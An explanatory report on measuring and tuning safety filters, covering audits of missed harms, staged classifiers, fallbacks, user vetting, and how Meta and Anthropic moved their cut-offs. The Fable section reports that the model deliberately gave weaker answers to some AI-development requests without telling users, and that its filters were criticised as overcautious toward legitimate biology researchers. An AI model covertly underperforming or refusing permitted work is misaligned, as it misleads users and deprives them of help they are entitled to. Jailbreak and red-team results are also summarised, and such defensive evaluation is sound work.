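At the invented chatbot's middle setting, the filter leaves 98,842 messages a day unflagged, and 40 of them (0.04%) are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages contains no harmful ones about two-thirds of the time. Suppose reviewers read such a sample as well as all the flagged messages. The filter's true sensitivity is 80%, but no possible sample result gives an estimate close to that. If the reviewers find no harmful messages in the sample, they will estimate sensitivity at 100%. Each harmful message in the sample represents about 99 among all unflagged messages, so finding one lowers the estimate to 62%, and finding two lowers it to 45%.

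If reviewers find no harm in *n* randomly chosen messages, they can still estimate an upper limit on the miss rate. By the rule of three, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3 ÷ *n*. The table applies this rule to the chatbot, whose reviewers can read 600 messages a day.

| Clean reviews | Days of full capacity | Highest plausible harm rate | Missed harms a day at that rate | Sensitivity at that rate |
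|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.5% | 494 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.3% | 297 | 35% |
| 7,500 | 12.5 | 0.04% | 40 | 80% |

Showing that the rate is below 0.04% therefore takes about 7,500 reviews that find no harmful messages, or more than twelve days of the reviewers' full time. The chatbot's filter would probably fail this test because its true rate is 0.04%. At that rate, 7,500 messages contain three harmful ones on average, and a sample of that size would contain none only about 5% of the time. To measure the rate to within 50% of its value, reviewers would need to find about 15 missed harms, which would take about 38,000 reviews, or 63 days.

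These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes. People often miss targets this rare, and if the reviewers missed 30% of them, the test would need about 10,700 clean reviews instead of 7,500. False alarms distort the result even more. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless message in 1,000 as harmful would report a rate of about 0.14%, more than three times the true rate.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), for example, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because the company had changed its reviewers' training and workflows. A second reading of every message that an auditor marks as harmful is a safeguard that takes little time, because auditors mark so few messages as harmful.

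### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

Many missed harms score just below the cut-off. In the invented example, the 4,022 messages that only the strict setting would flag contain 30 of the middle setting's 40 missed harms. If reviewers checked 1,000 of these messages, they would find seven or eight harms and could estimate the group's total fairly well. They would learn nothing about the other 10 harms, which are among 94,820 messages with lower scores.

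The operator can sample both groups at different rates and weight each harmful message found by the number of messages it represents. The standard formula assigns only about a quarter of the reviews to messages near the cut-off, because the low-scoring group is so large. With that split, 1,000 reviews give an estimate as precise as about 2,300 reviews of messages chosen purely at random. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this kind of sampling for estimating recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a related system that Pinterest uses. The system uses a model's scores to help choose a sample, labels the sample with a language model, and produces a daily estimate with a confidence interval.

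This design is worst at finding harms that the filter confidently scores as safe, such as requests in a new slang. With about 740 reviews in the low-scoring group, reviewers would find no harms 92% of the time, and otherwise each harm they found would add 128 to the estimate. With only 50 reviews, each would add about 1,900. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in estimates of rare language-model failures, where a sampling plan that neglects some of the failures can produce enormous weights and a useless estimate.

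### Combining AI labels with human ones

An AI model can label every unflagged message for much less than people can, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to correct them:

*estimated harm rate = AI's rate in all messages − (AI's rate in the human sample − human rate in the human sample)*

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average, even if the AI is biased, provided that people label a random sample correctly. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) applied a version of the method to search results at Amazon. Adding an AI's judgements to 30 human labels cut the standard error by 21%, about as much as labelling 18 more items by hand would.

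Gains like this are unlikely for rare harms. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that the basic method is better than human labels alone only if the AI and the humans disagree less often than harm occurs. For the chatbot, they would have to disagree on fewer than about 4 messages in 10,000. Suppose the AI catches 90% of the missed harms and wrongly marks 1% of harmless messages as harmful. The estimate would then have about 25 times the variance of one based on human labels alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the AI's labels less weight when they are less informative, but in this example it would save only about 3% of the human reviews.

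Before paying for human labels, an operator can estimate how many it needs using the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). When the AI's predictions are uninformative, these formulas reduce to the ordinary ones for human labels.

AI labels may be more useful for deciding what people should read. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) concentrate human labels on the items where the AI predictions are most uncertain, then reweight the results. The AI in the example would mark about 1,000 of the chatbot's unflagged messages, including 36 of the 40 missed harms. Reviewers could read them all in less than two days. In practice, though, an AI trained on data similar to the filter's may miss the same harms, so the operator would still need a random sample of the messages the AI didn't mark.

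The operator also has to follow the sampling plan. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. Reviewers break that assumption if they find a cluster of harmful messages and start searching nearby, although newer methods allow some kinds of adaptive sampling.

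### Learning from appeals and incident reports

Users find some errors without any audit. They appeal when a filter wrongly blocks them, and they sometimes report harmful content that it let through. The people who complain aren't typical, so the operator can't estimate an error rate from complaints alone. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, show that complaints can still put a limit on one. Each confirmed report is a missed harm, so the true number of misses is at least as high as the number of confirmed reports:

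*sensitivity ≤ harms caught ÷ (harms caught + confirmed missed harms)*

If a filter caught 160 harms in a day and the chatbot's operator confirms 20 reports of harms it missed that day, the filter's sensitivity was at most 89% (160 of 180), which is enough to refute a vendor's claim of 95%. If nobody reports anything, the upper limit stays at 100% and the operator learns nothing. The number caught has to include harms that the operator stopped in any other way, or the upper limit will be too low.

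Appeals work the same way for false positives. In one of the paper's examples, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, so at least 4.7% were wrong by its own standards. If it promised an error rate of at most 3%, it missed that target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. A platform could hide the problem by granting fewer appeals, so a fall in reversals isn't evidence of improvement.

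Estimating the total number of missed harms from the overlap between an audit and user reports would probably give too low a figure. Ecologists use this method to estimate an animal population from how many tagged animals they catch again, but it requires the two sources to be independent. Agarwal and colleagues reject it for appeals because an obvious mistake is more likely both to stand out in an audit and to provoke an appeal. Obvious missed harms are probably also more likely to show up in both audits and user reports.

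A chatbot is likely to get fewer reports than a social network, because no bystander sees a private conversation. A user who wanted dangerous instructions has no reason to report receiving them, and someone who followed bad medical advice may never learn that it made them ill.

### How many reviews to spend on auditing

Auditing unflagged messages takes reviewers' time away from the queue of flagged ones. At 600 reviews a day, reading one more flagged message finds about 0.063 harms on average, while reading a random unflagged message finds 0.0004. An audit is therefore worthwhile only if it might change what the operator does. Economists use the term "value of information" for how much learning something first is expected to improve a decision.

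Suppose the chatbot's operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of request is getting past the filter, raising the number of harms it misses from 40 a day to 240. If so, a fix would stop 100 of these a day, but running it would take up time in which reviewers would otherwise catch 20. Without an audit, the fix isn't worth introducing, because a 10% chance of stopping 100 harms a day averages out to 10, fewer than the 20 that reviewers would otherwise catch. With an audit, the operator can wait to see whether reviewers find enough harmful messages to justify the fix. The table gives the expected results over 90 days, using invented figures and ignoring the delay during the audit.

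| Random reviews | Harmful messages needed to justify the fix | Chance of detecting the problem if it exists | Harms prevented, after the fix's costs | Harms let through because of the audit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 70% | 401 | 63 | 338 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 93% | 614 | 188 | 426 |
| 7,500 | 9 | 99% | 709 | 470 | 239 |

The middle option, 3,000 reviews, is the best of the three. Demonstrating a rate below 0.04% would take 7,500 reviews and lead to only a slightly better decision, so the extra reviews would be a poor use of reviewers' time here. The choice also depends on how long the decision will last. If the operator expected to replace the filter within two weeks, even 1,000 reviews would result in more harms than they prevented.

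Harmful traffic changes, so a small permanent audit may be better than an occasional large one. If reviewers read 33 random messages a day, they would audit about 1,000 a month but catch about two fewer harms a day.

### What the EU requires platforms to publish

Most of what outsiders know about filters' error rates comes from the reports that social media companies must publish under the Digital Services Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system and to describe how they calculated them. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language, and in the first round only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Platforms must also report a measure of exposure, such as the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. The regulation lists the miss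 rate only as an example of a figure they may include.

The regulation calls for recall "for automatically removed content", but nobody can calculate recall without knowing how much harmful content stayed up. TikTok may have got around this by reporting a different measure. Trujillo and colleagues list its recall as 93.8%, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives the same number as the share of violating content that automated systems acted on without prior human review. If the two are the same measurement, TikTok's "recall" probably leaves out violations that nobody found, which is another case of verification bias.

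Facebook used to publicise a similar number, the share of the hate speech it removed that it had found before users reported it. That share had passed 97% by 2021, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence its most important metric. The company estimates prevalence by sampling views, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.20–0.21%. Prevalence includes views of harmful posts that Facebook later removed (Facebook, 2019), so it measures users' exposure rather than the filter's miss rate.

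Precision is easier to measure, but the figures still depend on what a company counts. Meta's global report puts Facebook's precision at about 91%, while its EU report for the previous half-year gave 96% for automated moderation. Appeals reveal only some of the wrongful removals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. But Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that many people whose posts a platform wrongly removes never appeal. Davy compares these cases to unreported crimes, with the difference that a platform can sample its own content and have people judge it.

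The rules also set no minimum standard and don't define accuracy precisely. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform could define it as the share of its decisions that weren't overturned after a user complaint, and then improve its score by rejecting more complaints. They propose that platforms declare error targets in advance and publish them alongside the numbers of reversed removals and confirmed misses. Outsiders could then use simple arithmetic to catch some cases where a platform exceeded its target, although a platform could still set a target so lax that it would be easy to meet.

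## Staged filters, fallbacks and vetted access

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. An operator can sometimes reduce the total harm from errors by checking flagged items a second time, responding to a flag with something milder than a block, or finding out who its users are.

### Checking flagged items again

Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more expensive confirmatory one, as they do for HIV and hepatitis. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) models this approach for COVID-19. It assumes that a rapid test finds 70% of infections and wrongly flags 3% of uninfected people, while a laboratory test finds 90% and wrongly flags 2%. If border staff screen 100,000 travellers, 50 of them infected, and give the laboratory test only to those who test positive on the rapid one, the laboratory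 runs 3,034 tests instead of 100,000. False positives fall from about 3,000 with the rapid test alone to about 60. But the two tests together find only 63% of infections, fewer than either finds alone.

Both checks have to flag an item before anyone acts on it, so if their errors are independent, their rates multiply:

*combined sensitivity = first sensitivity × second sensitivity*

*combined false positive rate = first false positive rate × second false positive rate*

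Suppose the operator of the hypothetical chatbot uses the strict setting as a first stage and adds a second check that keeps 95% of the true flags and clears 90% of the false ones. About 180 of the 190 harmful messages stay flagged, along with 499 of the 4,990 harmless ones. The table compares this two-stage filter with single filters, assuming reviewers read 600 flags a day in random order.

| Filter | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags a day | Precision | Harms caught by 600 random reviews |
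|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alone | 95% | 5% | 5,180 | 4% | 22 |
| Middle alone | 80% | 1% | 1,158 | 14% | 83 |
| Strict, then second check | 90% | 0.5% | about 680 | 27% | 159 |

The staged filter makes fewer errors of both kinds than the middle setting, which changing the cut-off alone could not achieve. To catch 159 harms without the second check, reviewers would have to read about 1,140 messages, starting with the highest scores. The extra 540 reviews would cost $270 a day. The second check examines 5,180 messages, so it saves money if it costs less than about 5 cents a message.

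Staging also changes where the first cut-off should be. A false positive at the first stage now only triggers a second check, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares to escalating a request to a manager instead of declining it. The operator can therefore tolerate many more false positives at that stage. A miss there, however, is as bad as before. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) points out that an insensitive first test harms the whole sequence even when the second test is excellent.

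### When both checks make the same mistakes

The multiplication is always right if the developer measures the second check on items that the first one flagged. If the developer measures it on ordinary traffic, the multiplication is right only when the two checks' errors are independent. Otherwise the formula needs another term, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives as:

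*combined rate = first rate × second rate + covariance*

The covariance is positive when the two checks tend to flag the same items. This overlap raises sensitivity slightly, because the second check confirms more of the true flags. It raises the false positive rate much more, because the second check is most likely to wrongly flag the same harmless messages as the first.

In the next table, across all traffic, the chatbot's second check catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Only the correlation between the two checks varies, and each value applies to both harmful and harmless messages.

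| Correlation | Harmful messages still flagged | Harmless messages still flagged | Precision | Harms caught by 600 random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 499 | 27% | 159 |
| 0.25 | 183 | 2,130 | 8% | 47 |
| 0.5 | 185 | 3,761 | 5% | 28 |

Even a correlation of 0.25 removes most of the benefit, and real correlations can be higher. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed 1,309 patients with bowel symptoms who took the same stool test twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, 129 had a false positive the first time, and the correlation between the two results was 0.48. The repeat test cleared 66 of those 129 patients. It would have cleared about 118 if the errors had been independent. A harmless condition that causes bleeding would probably trigger both tests.

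According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, two tests can reasonably be assumed independent only when they rest on different biology. *Agentic Security* (2026) applies the same idea to AI tools that look for software flaws. In its example, a second model raises precision from 14% to 57% if its errors are independent of the first model's. It describes two prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency". The paper recommends a second stage that comes from a different company, examines a different type of evidence, or applies a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake.

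### Staged filters in use

Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show how much staging can save. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked users' requests and another checked the model's answers. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

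In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced these with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing power than the pair. They then added a first stage, about a third of the size of the second, which passed around 10% of traffic on to the second. They also made the second-stage classifier more efficient, which alone cut the computing power needed threefold. Together, the two changes cut it by a factor of 5.4.

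A simple formula explains why the first stage limited the saving:

*cost per item = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check*

If the second check uses 1 unit of computing power per item, the two stages together use 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the first stage with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. The probe needs almost no extra computing power because the main model has already computed that activity. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the formula's total to about 0.055 units per item. This eightfold cut matches the one they reported. The final system used about one-fortieth of the computing power of their single classifier.

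In a month-long trial on live traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the paper's rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic, so by that comparison the drop was about a third. The two-stage system without the probe refused only 0.036%, less than the final system. The final system's clearest improvement was its lower cost.

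Cunningham and colleagues also paid outsiders to attack each system, a practice called red-teaming. The attackers had eight forbidden questions, and a method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got detailed answers to more than five of them. They found one in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts against the final system, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. Because there was only one success, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand, so the result is consistent with better protection but doesn't establish it.

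The final system also differs from a textbook cascade in that its second stage averages the probe's score with the larger classifier's, at nearly equal weight, instead of overruling the first stage. This works because the two scores were less correlated on jailbreak attempts than those of two ordinary classifiers.

Google DeepMind uses probes in a similar way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) relied on the probe alone when its score was very high or very low, and sent the rest, about 8% of requests, to a language model. The combination had a slightly lower error than the language model alone, although the margins of error overlapped, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much.

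Their cut-offs also imply how bad a missed attack is relative to a false positive. They gave the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, and harmless requests are far more common than attacks, so the heavier weight doesn't mean that each false positive is worse than a missed attack. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the weights would imply that a missed attack is about 100 times as bad as a false positive.

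### When a second stage doesn't help

A cheap first stage can miss most attacks of a new type. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tests filters for attacks on websites using Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. Jev alone flagged 99% of one type of attack that was missing from its training examples. When a simple model of character patterns chose which 20% of traffic Jev would see, the pair flagged only 19% of those attacks. The pair flagged 79% when the first stage was a stronger language model, and 97% when it was a set of rules that measured how unusual a request looked. Running Jev on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year, so any of these first stages could save at most about $75,000 a year. An operator should be very sure of its first stage before accepting the risk of missed attacks for that saving.

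Operators can also apply a second check to items the first would let through. This raises sensitivity but adds false positives. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested such a design on 970 prompts, 720 of them labelled harmful. Jev blocked the prompts it scored highest and allowed those it scored lowest. For the rest, a small language model wrote an answer and Jev reviewed it before the user could see it.

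Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13, which cut the share of harmful prompts that got an answer from 6.5% to 5.6% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 4.0%. Jev blocked 7 of 36 answers to harmful prompts (19%) and 6 of 43 to harmless ones (14%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a multiplier of only 1.4 in Bayes' rule, compared with 9.5 for the chatbot's invented second check. Some answers that passed may have been safe despite the prompt, so the 1.4 probably understates the reviewer's skill.

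The design was probably weaker because the same model made both judgements and, at the second stage, saw the answer without the question. A single check with a better cut-off also refused 4.0% of harmless prompts and let through only 4.6% of harmful ones. After Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned both stages together, the staged version did slightly better, at 3.9%, but they chose and tested the cut-offs on the same prompts. When they chose cut-offs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the gain disappeared. An operator should therefore compare a proposed second stage with a retuned single filter as well as with its current one.

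### Milder responses to a flag

The break-even probability falls when a false positive does less damage. Suppose the chatbot's operator sends flagged messages to a less capable model instead of blocking them, and this fallback does an innocent user only a fifth as much damage as a block. If the fallback prevents as much harm as a block, the break-even probability at a cost ratio of 100 falls from about 1% to about 0.2%. Of the messages that only the strict setting flags, 0.75% are harmful, so they are now worth sending to the fallback.

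But the fallback may prevent less harm, because the weaker model could still give a dangerous answer. The table shows the chatbot's daily error score, counting a wrongly blocked message as 1, a fallback for a harmless message as 0.2, and a missed harm as 100.

| Policy | Fallback prevents all the harm | Fallback prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| Block the middle setting's flags, allow the rest | 4,998 | 4,998 |
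| Use the fallback for all the strict setting's flags | 1,998 | 11,498 |
| Block the middle setting's flags, use the fallback for the strict setting's other flags | 2,796 | 4,296 |

Using the fallback for everything is the best policy if the fallback always works. If it works only half the time, this policy is very bad, because it lets through half the damage from the most obviously harmful messages. The mixed policy is better than blocking alone in both cases, so an operator who is unsure how well its fallback works should still block the highest-scoring messages.

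Fallbacks to a weaker model suit harms that require an unusually capable one, such as finding new flaws in software. They suit the health chatbot less well, because a weaker model may be more likely to recommend a wrong dose. Its operator could instead provide general safety information and a poisons helpline number. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar partial answer. When a user asks for working attack code for a published software flaw, the standard model may decline to write it and offer a tool that checks whether the user's own software has the flaw.

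For AI agents, the milder response may be to ask the user to confirm an action. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a filter trained to allow an agent's action, refuse it or ask for confirmation. On test data, the filter asked for confirmation of 5% of the actions it should have allowed, and failed to ask for 5% of those that needed confirmation. On an email service that wasn't in its training data, these rates were 16% and 8%. The operator can adjust how confident the filter must be to allow an action without asking. The confidence threshold with the fewest errors was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a customer-support system.

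A single question is a small interruption, but needless ones add up for the same reason that false flags do. About a third of the test actions needed a question. If only 2% did, the same error rates would produce roughly five needless questions for every two useful ones, and users might start approving everything. Questions and warnings also work only against mistakes, because a user who wants to do harm will click "yes".

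### Vetting users

An operator that can tell groups of users apart can use a different cut-off for each. Suppose the chatbot's operator verifies the identity of doctors and nurses, who send 30,000 of the 100,000 daily messages but only 5 of the 200 harmful ones. Harmful messages then make up about 0.02% of verified users' messages and 0.28% of everyone else's. At a cost ratio of 100, the middle setting is best only when that share is between about 0.03% and 0.27%, so verified users should get the lax setting and everyone else the strict one.

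The daily cost falls by only 5%, from 4,998 with the middle setting for everyone to about 4,745. The effect on each group is much larger, as false positives fall from 300 to 30 a day among verified users and rise from about 700 to 3,490 among unverified users. If the operator instead kept the middle setting for unverified users, it would still get almost half of the saving and avoid about 2,800 of those false positives a day.

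Vetting is more valuable when it also changes how harmful a false positive is relative to a false negative. If a filter wrongly stops a security engineer from testing a hospital's software, the hospital may be left exposed, so the error does more harm than wrongly refusing a curious student. OpenAI applies this reasoning in its trusted access programme. Approved defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malicious software or check that a fix works, but the filters still block activity such as stealing passwords. OpenAI also offers a more permissive model, with stricter verification and monitoring, for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems.

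Relaxed filters give attackers a reason to steal verified accounts. In the chatbot example, the lax setting would no longer be best for verified users if they sent four more harmful messages a day, and one stolen account could send that many. OpenAI requires individual members to secure their accounts with a physical security key. Those who don't will return to the standard level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

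These requirements exclude some legitimate users. To verify identity, OpenAI asks for an original, unexpired government ID from a supported country and a device that can photograph it clearly. Organisations may have to provide current business documents. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lists the most permissive cyber models only for approved organisations. An independent researcher without a company, a volunteer who maintains widely used software, or a refugee without a passport could have a good reason for access but be unable to prove it. A health chatbot that asked for a medical licence would similarly exclude community health workers who don't have one.

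Vetting is itself a filter, with its own false positives and missed harms. OpenAI currently allows no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff can't overturn the result or explain it. Without appeals, OpenAI loses one of the few sources of evidence about how many legitimate users it turns away. The company once removed access from some individual users after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised for the error and invited those it had emailed to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

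An operator can reduce these losses by accepting other kinds of evidence. The chatbot's operator, for example, could let a clinic vouch for its staff, or gradually relax the filter for accounts with a long record of ordinary use. Either route would let in some people who mean harm, so the operator would have to audit accounts admitted this way separately and tighten their cut-off if misuse became more common among them.

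## Cut-offs that companies have moved

Companies sometimes explain why they moved a cut-off, though they seldom explain how they chose it. Since January 2025, Meta has required more evidence before its software removes a post, OpenAI has made it easier for staff to report a dangerous user to the police, and Anthropic has tightened some of the filters on its Fable models and loosened others. Each company accepted more of one kind of error to reduce the other, and each has published some information about the results.

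### Anthropic's filters for Fable

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and sent most of its biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because well-funded attackers might want help with risky research and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, did better than AI models built specifically for protein work at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy developers need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

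Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly, and later explained that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the broad filter did biologists very little harm, because they would have been using an older model either way, and everyone else got the new one sooner. This argument weakens once the model is out and a more precise filter is feasible, because each false positive then deprives the user of something they could have had.

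Anthropic also argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The strength of this argument depends on how much a fallback costs innocent users, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose one biology request in 10 million would help someone make a weapon, and a fallback costs an innocent user the equivalent of 10 cents. Sending every biology request to the fallback then costs about $1 million for each dangerous request it stops. If one in 1,000 of those dangerous requests would have led to an attack, the filter is worthwhile when an attack would do more than $1 billion of damage, and a severe pandemic would do far more. But if the average fallback costs $10, because many users are researchers who lose hours of work, an attack would have to do more than $100 billion of damage.

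The right cut-off depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, objects that the company relied largely on subjective evidence and disclosed no independent assessment.

At launch, Anthropic reported that its filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified flags and covers every type of request, so it isn't a false positive rate. If 2% of sessions were about biology, the filters could have triggered in all of them while the total stayed below 5%.

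The evidence on missed harms came mostly from attempts to break the cybersecurity filters. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and didn't find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. These results suggest such an attack takes a lot of effort, but they don't show what share of harmful requests gets through in ordinary use.

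#### The July change

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. The 99% figure measures the filter's sensitivity to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter blocks new ones.

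Tightening the filter here was a strange choice by the break-even formula, because refused users could have used another model. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own cheaper Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

A better argument for the change is that attackers keep trying. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model, so a jailbreak that got only slightly past the filter would unlock requests that were probably harmless. No legitimate user could get an answer from Fable 5 during the suspension, so if the new classifier helped to end it, that alone could have justified a great many false positives.

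#### Complaints and a narrower filter

Researchers began complaining within hours of the launch. Some objected to the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported. Others were angrier that the model gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user, a practice Goldman (2026) describes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Behnam Neyshabur, a former employee, complained that the restrictions would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined the company and liked the model, found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

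By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make the hidden filter visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hidden interventions damage trust, and they also make false positives harder to measure because users can't report the ones they don't know about.

In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Staff rewrote the rules it learns from, described harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained it on new data. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the fallback model. Questions about symptoms and lab results now usually get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model, which is now Opus 5.

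Part of this gain came from a filter that better distinguishes harmless questions from risky ones. Anthropic's diagram of the change also shows the boundary moving into the old safety margin, so the company probably accepted some extra risk too. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the better filter and how much from the looser cut-off.

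The 85% figure is also hard to interpret without a starting rate, because a fall from 20% to 3% and one from 2% to 0.3% are both 85% cuts. The August announcement applies the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch page for the next version, applies it to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology.

That page has a similar problem with cybersecurity. It reports 60% fewer false positives in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per session in another. Part of the drop came from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. The filter was right to block requests to find flaws under the old rule, but the model should now answer them. The change may well help people who defend software, but it doesn't mean the filter became 60% more accurate.

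Anthropic seems to track false positives by category. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers) and advanced AI development as the categories with the lowest false positive rates in September 2026, but doesn't give the rates. To deter coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests it blocks in those categories even when the user gets no output from Fable, so some users pay for requests that were wrongly flagged.

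#### From broad filters to a pause

Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 and keep the same division. Fable is available to everyone, while the less restricted Mythos is available to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Biologists can apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes only the biology filters for professional research. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government.

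Three weeks after that release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He argues that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

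In June, Anthropic preferred a broad filter to a delay, but in November it preferred the delay. These decisions can be consistent, because a broad filter reduces risk only if it reliably stops the most dangerous requests, and a missed request can do more harm when the model is more capable. But a delay also withholds the new model from all harmless users, who lose more with each month it lasts.

### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

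Meta moved in the opposite direction to Anthropic's launch policy. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (7 January 2025), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Facebook and Instagram's filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations instead of scanning for every kind of violation. For milder violations, the company would wait until someone reported a post. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that these changes meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

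In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. At two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes.

Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information, raised cut-offs, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a total reduction of more than 75% in weekly mistakes.

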